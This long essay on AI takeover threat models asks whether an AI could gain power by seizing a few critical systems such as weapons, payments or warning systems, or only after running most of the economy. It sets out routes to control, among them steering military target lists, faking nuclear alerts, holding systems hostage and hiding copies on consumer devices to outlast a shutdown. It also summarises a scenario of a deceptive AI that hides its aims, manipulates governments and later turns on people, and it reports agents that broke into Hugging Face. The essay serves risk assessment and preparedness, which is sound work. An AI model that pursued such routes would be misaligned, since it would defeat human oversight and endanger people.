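
Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, uses AI to help the US military find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams of officers had shared the work equally around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

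One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

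The officials' criticism could be right even if a human approved every strike, which may well have happened. An officer who checks the evidence independently before approving a target makes the decision, while one who sees only the system's summary and has hundreds more to review does little more than let the strike go ahead. Public information doesn't show which better describes the officers who used Maven.

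If officers rarely check the targets an AI recommends, an AI with aims of its own could steer an army's attacks without controlling any weapons. It might have its opponents killed by adding their buildings to the target list. But this would work only while officers trusted it, and a series of strange targets would make them check its recommendations. It also could not make the army start or stop a war.

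### Drones and the rules for them

An AI that controlled armed vehicles would not have to persuade an officer to use them, a concern Davidson and colleagues raised in their work on coups. Most military drones still depend on a link to an operator, so whoever runs the link can ground them, as Ukraine found when Musk cut off Starlink.

Armies have a strong reason to build drones that don't depend on control links, because enemies jam the links. A drone that can choose and attack a target by itself keeps working when its link fails, but its owner can't call it back. This makes it harder for the owner to stop a drone if an AI has changed its orders before launch. The owner's remaining safeguard is that a small drone's battery rarely lasts much more than an hour.

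The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A single command need not use a single control system, but if it did, an intruder would have only one system to break into, and a faulty update could affect the whole fleet.

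*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

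Rules could not restrain an AI that had already taken over a weapon. They could help if they made governments build weapons that people can disable, or keep crews in some weapons. Governments that expect their enemies to ignore the rules will be reluctant to do either.

### Nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then. These are political statements, and no inspector checks whether governments follow them.

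Human decisions also depend on the information available. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An AI that controlled the warning system could make a false alarm more convincing by showing hundreds. It would not need access to the missiles, although officers would have a reason to doubt the warning if separate radars detected nothing.

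Nuclear weapons would be little use for governing people. If an AI still needed human power stations and chip factories, threatening nuclear war would have the same structure as the payment game, with far larger losses on both sides. The threat might deter people from shutting the AI down, but it would be a poor way to make them build a data centre.

### Are weapons the decisive system?

Weapons arguably matter more than any other system, because force can protect control of all the others. For example, an AI that controlled a payment network could keep its leverage much longer if it also had drones to attack anyone building a new one. The same drones could keep engineers away from substations or guard the data centres where the AI runs.

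Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz likewise depended on missiles and drones. Military force also costs little compared with what it can protect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at about 2.5% of world output in 2024, so judged by share of output alone, weapons fit the chokepoint view very well.

Weapons fit the rest of the definition of a chokepoint badly, because no single party controls them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many more have capable armies. An AI that took over every American drone would still face the Chinese and Russian armed forces, which use different software and would have strong reasons to destroy it. Even within one country, the army, navy and air force run many separate systems, some decades old and hardly connected to the others.

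Weapons also run out. If an AI seized 50,000 attack drones and used 2,000 a day, they would last 25 days. The AI would then need a factory and people to supply it with motors, batteries and explosives. Larger weapons need even more support. A fighter aircraft needs fuel, spare parts and several hours of maintenance for each hour of flight, and people do nearly all of that work.

This reply is more convincing about the world as a whole than about a single country. If an AI controlled a country with nuclear weapons, other states might leave it alone, much as they leave one another alone now. Inside that country, the AI would take over the fuel depots and arms factories along with the weapons, and would only need their workers to keep doing their jobs. But mechanics who knew that an AI had seized their air force might refuse to work, unlike soldiers after an ordinary coup. Threatening them into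 working would be risky, since a badly fitted part can bring down an aircraft weeks later.

The need for crews and suppliers is a strong protection against AI control of weapons while people do this work, but armed forces are trying to reduce that need. They could automate their drones, depots and arms factories without raising AI's share of economic output much. The supply chain behind them is much larger, since arms factories buy steel, chips and fuel from the same companies as everyone else. An AI that had to run all of that by itself would be much closer to having the large share of output that the output view describes.

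## How long a hold on critical systems could last

An AI could seize a critical system without its own power stations and arms factories, but it would need them, or people willing to run them for it, by the time it lost control of the system.

Let R be the time people need to retake the system or replace it, whichever is quicker. Let S be the time the AI needs before it can do without people. Both start when the AI takes control, so R includes the time people spend noticing what has happened and deciding what to do. A single hold on a single system can turn into lasting power only if

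R > S

Both sides of the dispute could accept that the AI has to replace people before they replace it. Someone who holds the output view expects S to be much longer than R, because the AI would have most of an economy to build. The chokepoint view requires either a system that people can't replace for years or an AI that can add one hold to another until it no longer needs anyone.

R was about six hours for the 2015 Ukrainian power cut and about six months for American masks. Estimates for Chinese rare earths range from two years to more than ten. For S, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

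On either forecast, an AI that took control of a critical system today would probably lose it too soon. In 2033, S would be about three years if Cotra is right and still more than forty if Lee is right. On Cotra's forecast, control of a system as hard to replace as rare earths might then last long enough.

S also depends on what people do. Both forecasts assume that companies keep building robots and chip factories because it is profitable. After an open threat from an AI, many companies would probably stop, and S would grow. The AI could try to make R grow too, by force if it had weapons.

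An AI that couldn't hold one system for long enough might take another before it lost the first. If each hold lasted a year and the AI had a 90% chance of gaining the next one in time, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 39%, because it would have to succeed nine times in a row. Lasting fifty years would require 49 successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The 90% is an invented figure, and the actual chance might rise as the AI gathered resources or fall as people became more alert.

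### Living on scavenged parts

In 2025, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a commenter who writes as Noosphere89 argued online about how much industry an AI would need to survive. Noosphere89 made a version of the survival argument, saying that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people are no longer needed. Without human maintenance, Noosphere89 expected the AI to run out of electricity within two weeks.

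The evidence for the two-week estimate was two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. But a power grid can't run for long without its operators, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Every human has died, and one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a single solar-powered chip and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from scrap. Solar cells last about thirty years and chips reportedly for decades, so Byrnes saw nothing that would break within weeks.

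Byrnes accepted that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but thought it could use much simpler methods than the chip industry uses today. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than ASML's, but so slow that no company would use them for mass production. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them.

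Noosphere89 thinks automating the economy is the hard part, but conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Noosphere89 hadn't realised that Byrnes's AI was independent in this way.

But the thought experiment gives the AI unlimited time by removing everyone who might stop it. If the two robots doubled their number every six months, there would be only 32 after two years and about two million after ten. If people were still around, somebody would notice robots taking solar panels off roofs well before there were enough robots to matter. Byrnes also assumed that a human-level AI would fit on one chip, which Noosphere89 granted only for the sake of argument.

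Given this exchange, S looks closer to the time needed to gather and protect a modest stock of hardware than to the time needed to automate an economy. Protecting the hardware could be the harder part.

### Ruling while people do the work

Byrnes also pointed out that Stalin's rivals could have jailed him if they had caught him in time, and asked why an AI couldn't become a dictator the same way. Noosphere89 answered that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful post, made alliances that he later broke, and took over a working country, so he didn't have to build one. Noosphere89 expects a successful AI takeover, if there is one, to look much like Stalin's.

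An AI that ruled this way, as Cotra thinks plausible, could put off becoming self-sufficient for a long time. Its hold would last until enough of the people doing its physical work stopped.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI population would need to keep it going. Cotra asked about one maintained by a thousand unskilled workers under its direction. Lee expects something like this a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. He argued that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra explained that she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining jobs. Lee didn't accept that either, because those jobs are so widely scattered.

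The number of workers the AI needed would determine how selective it could be. Five thousand is fewer than one in a million of the people alive, so the AI could probably find that many who wanted the job. Ten million is about one in 800, so it would have to employ people with ordinary loyalties. If only one in a thousand of them turned to sabotage, the AI would face 10,000 saboteurs.

Lee doesn't think people would tolerate taking orders through an earpiece from an AI that ran their society, and he hopes they wouldn't. History gives limited support for this view, since hated governments have kept tens of millions of people at work for decades. An AI could also pay well, and people who worked for a company with a human director might not know that an AI was giving the orders.

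An AI's hold on critical systems could last for decades or end within a week. Like the coups that Singh studied, it would depend on what the people involved believed about one another. A power station crew that walked out together might end it. The danger for people is that robots could end the AI's need for workers. With each job a robot took over, a later strike would do the AI less harm.

### Influence first, factories later

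*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes an AI that gets people to build its industrial base. In the version where nobody slows down, an American company deploys Agent-5, an AI that hides its aims. By the end of 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting it, many for hours a day.

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at that point, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. It would lose very little by waiting a few years, whereas an open attack might let people stop it permanently. Meanwhile, it gives useful advice, trades favours and mostly follows the rules. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

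Most of the factories are built afterwards. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where an AI plans everything. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high salaries, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The AIs do not turn on people until 2030, when they no longer need them.

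Agent-5 never needs S to be shorter than R, because nobody tries to take anything back from it. It makes no demand that would reveal it as an enemy. Its S is also short, since two governments and many investors are paying for the factories.

The scenario doesn't fit the chokepoint view neatly. By October 2027 AI is already doing a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and by December GDP is rising fast, so AI's share of output is no longer tiny when it gains control. But it lacks mines, factories and robots. The timing also depends on AI improving itself extraordinarily quickly. Even if these zones never grew, they would build 100 million robots in just over eight years, which is faster than Lee expects once a good prototype exists.

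### What people control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People currently control all five, which gives them chokepoints of their own. An AI might survive in one region with fewer.

Data centres are the quickest chokepoint to use against an AI, because an operator that knows which machines the AI is running on can stop them in minutes. If the operator refuses, someone else may be able to stop them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile. Their argument is about governments that fear one another, but an AI that had won over only one government would be vulnerable to the same kind of sabotage.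 Agent-5 avoids this only by reaching an agreement with its Chinese counterpart.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut off a rogue AI's electricity. Officials would first have to find out where the AI was running. Many data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force an unwilling company to shut down an AI is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak backstop at best.

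Withholding chips takes the longest to have an effect. If every factory stopped supplying an AI tomorrow, the chips it already had would keep working for years. But the AI couldn't grow much, and it couldn't become self-sufficient until it had learned to make its own chips. Withholding chips would therefore lengthen S but not shorten R. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, because governments that control the supply can decide who uses the technology.

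All of these also rely on legal authority. A judge can order an engineer to switch off a computer and the engineer will usually obey, whereas an AI has no such authority. This advantage holds only to the extent that the judge and the engineer are independent of the AI.

The AI would have the best chance of keeping its hold if it had already spread. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it once people relax. People would then have to keep their own hold on networks and data centres until they were sure they had found every copy, which would cost more the longer it took. A widespread power shutdown would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medicine, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when a loss of human control is imminent.

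The options for acting against an AI everywhere at once are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, finds that a worldwide internet shutdown would badly disrupt essential services and probably still leave gaps, because the internet has many separate routes. Vermeer also considers destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space. By a rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

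### Would people shut it down?

*Takeover Not Required*, the MIRI essay, grants that people could physically turn off an AI, or even the internet, but doubts that they would, because a shutdown requires agreement. Left and right trust no common authority, let alone one that America, Europe, Russia and China would all follow. An opposition would form however many scientists and generals called for a shutdown.

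The essay also concludes that each new AI system will be harder to shut down than the last. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. If it later removes the AI, it will look as if it is killing 100 patients a week, although it is only returning to a survival rate that everybody recently accepted.

In the essay's historical example, the American government briefly considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute after Thomas Edison died in 1931. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the country dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute instead.

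President Hoover gave a rather different account in *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931). He attributed the idea of a tribute to hundreds of citizens, and rejected turning off the generators because his inquiries showed that even an instant without power would kill somebody, given how much firefighting, water supply and hospitals depended on it. He didn't mention money or protests. There may well have been protests, but the statement suggests that one well-informed person made a sensible decision, since a cut would have killed people for the sake of a gesture. The example is good evidence that society quickly comes to depend on a new technology, but only weak evidence that people couldn't agree to switch it off in an emergency.

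Governments have closed very large systems within hours. On 11 September 2001, shortly after a third hijacked plane hit its target at 9:37 a.m., the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. More than 4,500 were in the air, and the agency had never before closed the country's airspace without advance planning. By 12:16 p.m. no commercial or private flights were left, according to *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021). The agency began letting planes fly again two days later.

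In March 1933 President Roosevelt stopped all American banking 36 hours after taking office. For a week people couldn't deposit, withdraw or transfer money. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* reports surprisingly little panic. Shops gave more credit, and a church in Texas accepted IOUs. The country got through a stoppage close to the one an AI in charge of payments might threaten. A modern economy might cope less well, since fewer people keep cash and shops hold smaller stocks.

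Iran has shown that a government can keep a system closed for much longer. When the war began in February 2026, Iranian internet traffic fell by 98% within hours. The government kept the internet shut for 88 days, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Iran’s internet shutdown surpasses 750 hours* gives the official estimate of the cost as $35.7 million a day. At that rate, the whole shutdown would have cost about $3 billion.

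At least within one country, these cases count against the essay's claim that a rapid shutdown is realistically impossible. But in each case one authority could order the closure, and the system did not resist. The two American closures also came after the danger had become obvious. Thousands of banks had failed in the three years before Roosevelt acted, and Hoover, who was still president when the crisis peaked, would not meet the officials who wanted a national closure.

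The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that stays quiet than against one that makes threats. An AI that stopped payments and issued demands would create the shared belief in danger that the author thinks people lack. An AI like Agent-5 would not create that belief, and experts could go on disagreeing about the danger for years. Even after an attack, the cause might be unclear. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants advised the president on a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

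Shutting down an AI with copies in several countries would also require those countries to agree, which none of the three closures required. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose arranging this agreement in advance. Governments would halt dangerous advances while people kept the AI applications that are safe today. That would avoid the hospital's dilemma, because nobody would have to give up a system that was already saving lives.

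The break-in at Hugging Face has made American politicians more interested in shutdowns. A bipartisan bill would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). In September, California's governor told state agencies to advance plans for their own switch (China Daily, *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models*, 2026). More proposals followed in November, but none of these had become law by 23 November (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*).

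Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. Air traffic controllers could clear the sky of planes in under three hours because they landed planes every day, but hardly anyone has practised finding and stopping an AI that is running in several companies' data centres at once.

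## What warning each view predicts

People are more likely to prepare for a shutdown if they can see that they may soon need one. The signs to look for depend on which view is right. An AI that had to run most of the economy before it gained leverage would leave very different signs from one that needed to control only a payment network.

| | If AI must run most of the economy first | If a few critical systems are enough |
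|---|---|---|
| Growth | Years of growth well above normal | Could stay ordinary until people had lost control |
| Jobs | AI displaces much of the workforce | Most people could still have their jobs |
| Industry | Robots, chip factories and power stations multiply, and machines run more of them | Little has to change |
| Access | Matters less while people can still do the work themselves | AI systems gain more permissions on critical systems, and owners find it harder to withdraw them |
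| Suppliers | Many firms use AI, whoever supplies it | Many critical services come to rely on the same few models |
| Incidents | Costly, but people recover | Agents exceed their instructions, hide what they do, or keep access after someone finds them |

The two sets of signs could appear together, as they do in *AI 2027*, where growth is already fast by the time Agent-5 has won over the government. The views differ in practice when growth, jobs and robots all look normal, which should reassure only people who hold the output view.

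### Signs that are public but hard to read

Governments already measure growth and jobs, and an economy growing by 15% a year would be easy to interpret. Many of the chokepoint signs are also public, such as how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and how few companies dominate cloud computing, but they are much harder to interpret.

If reported incidents rise from 20 one year to 100 the next while companies give agents ten times as many tasks, the rate per task has halved, but there have been five times as many chances for something to go badly wrong. Companies may also have just got better at noticing incidents. The details of a single incident can also support opposite conclusions. The agents at Hugging Face showed little interest in power, which is reassuring, but they worked together for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

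Access is even harder to track, because the facts are in private contracts and computer settings. A bank may announce that it uses AI to detect fraud, but it won't announce whether the AI can change its own permissions or how long its engineers would need to lock it out, and it may never have checked either.

### Why output can lag behind ability

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a good reason to still watch GDP, since it tends to go along with military power, technological progress and what a civilisation can produce. But Davidson distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the world, and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. In his most extreme case, regulation prevents almost all of AI's economic effects until an AI suddenly takes power by force.

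Slow adoption is the most familiar cause of delay. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), explains that fitting AI into a company's own systems is often expensive, and that gains on one task may disappear at the next. If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% checking it, an AI that doubles their writing speed saves only 20% of their total time.

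Physical equipment also limits output. In Davidson's growth model, if buildings, machines and technology stayed as they are, an unlimited supply of machine thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold. A fourfold rise would be easy to notice, but GDP would be a poor guide to AI growth beyond that point. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might fall far short of doubling GDP while making a large difference to what the AIs could do together.

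Secrecy also keeps a model's capabilities from showing up in GDP. If a developer uses its best model only for its own research, the model earns nothing from customers, and national accounts value a company's in-house research at roughly what it cost. A model that cost $5 billion therefore adds about the same to GDP whether it is mediocre or able to take over a country.

The last cause is how GDP weights goods. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by each good's share of spending. This can give odd results, as an imaginary economy with two goods shows.

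An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1 to a buyer, while an extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x to someone who already has x units. At first both goods cost 1 and each person can afford 67 units in total. People buy good 1 until another unit would be worth less than a unit of good 2, so they end up with 1 unit of good 1 and 66 of good 2.

Now let productivity in good 1 double every year while productivity in good 2 stays the same. After a year, good 1 costs half as much. People buy 2 units, because at that point another one is worth 1/2, which is exactly its price. They still spend 1/67 of their income on it, and the same thing happens every year after that. GDP growth is therefore

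(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

After ten years the economy makes about a thousand times as much of good 1, and GDP is up by 16%.

The example supports critics of GDP less than it first appears to, because in the full version the economy reaches this point only after growing by 30% a year for more than a decade, as people invent good 2 and learn to make a lot of it. Somebody watching GDP would have had plenty of warning. The example does show that growth can look ordinary while one kind of ability improves rapidly, provided that people spend little on it, as is the case with AI today. If AI accounts for a little under 1% of the American economy, as Korinek and McKelvey's estimate implies, then doubling its output in a year adds less than one percentage point to growth.

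GDP is also a poor measure of the difference between a large improvement and an enormous one. If AI made half of a $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket would cost $55, and if it made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost about $50.

### How far calm growth should reassure anyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI could soon take control from people, and economic growth then turns out to be ordinary. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely ordinary growth would be if AI could soon take control.

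Someone who holds the output view might put that at only 5%, and the chance of ordinary growth when danger is far off at 95%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that danger is near falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

Someone who holds the chokepoint view might think ordinary growth is 80% likely even when danger is near. Replacing 0.05 with 0.80 lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 8.6%. That is nearly fifteen times the other person's estimate, though both reasoned correctly from the same statistics.

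Someone who gives each view an even chance should use 42.5%, the average of 5% and 80%. The answer is then 4.7%, roughly halfway between the other two answers and about eight times the output view's figure.

With the same figures, fast growth would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 68% on the output view and to 31% on the chokepoint view. So GDP can still be a useful warning sign, even for people who are little reassured by slow growth.

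The chokepoint signs have the opposite weakness, because companies will probably give AI more access to save money whether or not danger is near. If growing access is 95% likely with danger near and 80% likely without it, seeing it raises the chance that danger is near from 10% to only about 12%. An agent that kept its access to a power grid after its owner tried to remove it would be stronger evidence, because that is more unusual. All of these probabilities are invented, and the conclusions change with them.

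### Slow takeoff without GDP

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by what makes it safer. He lists five features of the period before the first major point of no return:

- **Warning shots.** Smaller failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- **Heterogeneity.** The important AI systems differ from one another, and aren't all versions of one model.
- **Risk awareness.** Many more people are worried about AI.
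- **Multipolarity.** Progress is spread among many projects.
- **Craziness.** The world is already strange, with important things happening fast.

The more of these features there are, the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo admits the definition is vague, but he would rather work to make a relevant definition precise than settle for a precise one that misses what matters. Some of the features can also hurt as well as help. For example, it might be hard to agree on anything in a world full of rival projects and rapid change.

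He describes two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's output test give different results. In one, new technology takes years to spread through the economy, but an AI with hidden aims can take control much sooner because it only has to sideline its opponents, so people lose control before growth speeds up. They have had plenty of warning, though, because weaker AI has made fortunes, several alarming failures have occurred, and everyone is already worried. Annual growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%, so this takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test.

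The other scenario, with the $10,000-an-hour AI, would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test but is fast by Kokotajlo's definition. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a single system far ahead of the rest, so there is little variety, little competition and little time for warning shots.

Both scenarios are invented, so they show only that the test can fail in either direction. A critic might reply that every measure is imperfect and that GDP is at least already measured. Kokotajlo partly concedes this. He thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a significantly better measure, and would like someone to explore the idea.

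Market value has an advantage as an early warning sign, because investors pay today for profits they expect years from now. Soto and colleagues report that in 2026 financial markets responded strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs showed limited signs of change. But a share price reflects what shareholders expect to receive. An AI company might be valued highly because investors expect its systems to keep obeying customers, and an investor who expected an AI to seize power would have no obvious way to profit from being right.

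### What the 2026 figures show

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for the United States, but quarterly growth varies widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart with a quarter in 2025 at 4% and another at 0.2%. Growth averaged a little over 2% over the four quarters to September 2026. Davidson suggests 5% annual growth in the world economy as a sign that something very unusual is going on.

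AI investment is booming. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter, business spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software rose at 9.6% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

Much of that equipment is imported, so it adds less to GDP than the spending suggests. If an American company buys $100 million of imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but the national accounts subtract the same amount as imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that imports limit AI's net contribution for this reason.

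Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary a lot. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that technology investment made up half of the growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, on a broad measure that doesn't subtract imports. Soto and colleagues subtract imports and put AI's contribution to first-quarter growth at about 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They estimate that net imports of computers and parts alone took away 0.45 points. In the third quarter, AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

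This growth comes mostly from people building and buying machines for AI to run on. The output view predicts a different kind of growth, in what AI itself produces. More data centres would be useful to an AI on either view.

Revenue is a closer measure of what AI produces. You and Bye calculate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The latest figures add up to about $131 billion, though the two companies count sales differently. This pace may not last. *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its own filing that its growth may slow sharply.

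According to a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the biggest question is how much advanced AI earns before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars first, the economy will very probably pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the economy passes depends on how one values speculative investment in AI. The whole generative AI market was nearly $200 billion a year in August, which is still in the uncertain range. If it tripled every year, it would take about three and a half more years to reach $10 trillion.

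Productivity is the most disputed figure. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, published before the government revised GDP upwards. In manufacturing, where one would first look for the effects of large numbers of robots, the rate was 0.3%.

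CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, but argues that AI probably isn't the reason. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let their workforces shrink, so output per hour rose without any new technology. The industries that had held on to the most workers later cut hours the most. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut hours the most or where productivity sped up.

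CSIS also compares the present with the internet boom. Output grew by about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000, whereas since 2022 it has grown at roughly its pre-2022 pace, with fewer hours of work. The comparison is fairly convincing for the years it covers. But the detailed industry data end in 2024, before companies used AI agents on anything like today's scale, so they can't rule out a more recent effect.

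There are hints of such a warning in productivity data. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Soto and colleagues say a widening gap between industries exposed to AI and those that aren't could be early evidence of AI's effect, but their July comparison of broader industry groups found no clear break from earlier trends.

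Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had small effects on overall productivity and jobs so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Some workers at the start of their careers seem to have lost out, and early evidence that Soto and colleagues cite suggests this happens more through slower hiring than layoffs.

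The economy in late 2026 has an investment boom and very fast-growing AI companies, but not the mass displacement of workers or the robot industry that, on the output view, must come before AI gains leverage. This is quite reassuring if the output view is right. On the chokepoint view, we would expect roughly the same figures whether or not AI is gaining leverage.

### Whether incidents have led to action

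A warning shot helps only if people act on it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

The suit responds directly to an incident, and if California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to watch their agents more closely. But a lawsuit could easily last longer than a fast takeoff, and a judge can decide who should pay for one break-in without deciding what access AI should have to a payment network.

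Calls to slow down have also multiplied. On 28 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

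The incidents probably did not cause all of this. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and people had called for slower development long before July. The delay is also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days.

Of Kokotajlo's features, 2026 has brought warning shots and much more risk awareness. The response has mostly focused on how fast companies develop AI and who can shut it down. It has focused much less on which critical systems AI can reach, the question that matters most on the chokepoint view. There is also a danger that people will conclude from several incidents without serious harm that such incidents are harmless.

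### Measuring dependence

Bank regulators have faced a version of this problem, because a small bank can still be very hard to do without. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories. These include size and substitutability, which covers services such as payments and holding clients' investments. BNY, an American bank that holds more than $50 trillion for its clients, has long been on the list of globally important banks, although its own assets are about a tenth of JPMorgan Chase's.

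A bank's score in each category is its share of the sample's total, in hundredths of a percent, and its overall score is the average across categories. A bank with 1% in every category scores 100, and the list starts at 130. If this bank grew to 20% in substitutability and stayed at 1% in the rest, its average would be 480, but the committee caps the substitutability score at 500, which brings the average down to 180. The committee introduced the cap because the category was raising the scores of payment and custody banks more than it had intended.

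The bank still makes the list, so the method works better than ranking by size alone. But averaging the scores would be a mistake for AI, because a system that nobody can replace is dangerous even if it scores close to zero on everything else, and a cap would hide the cases that matter most.

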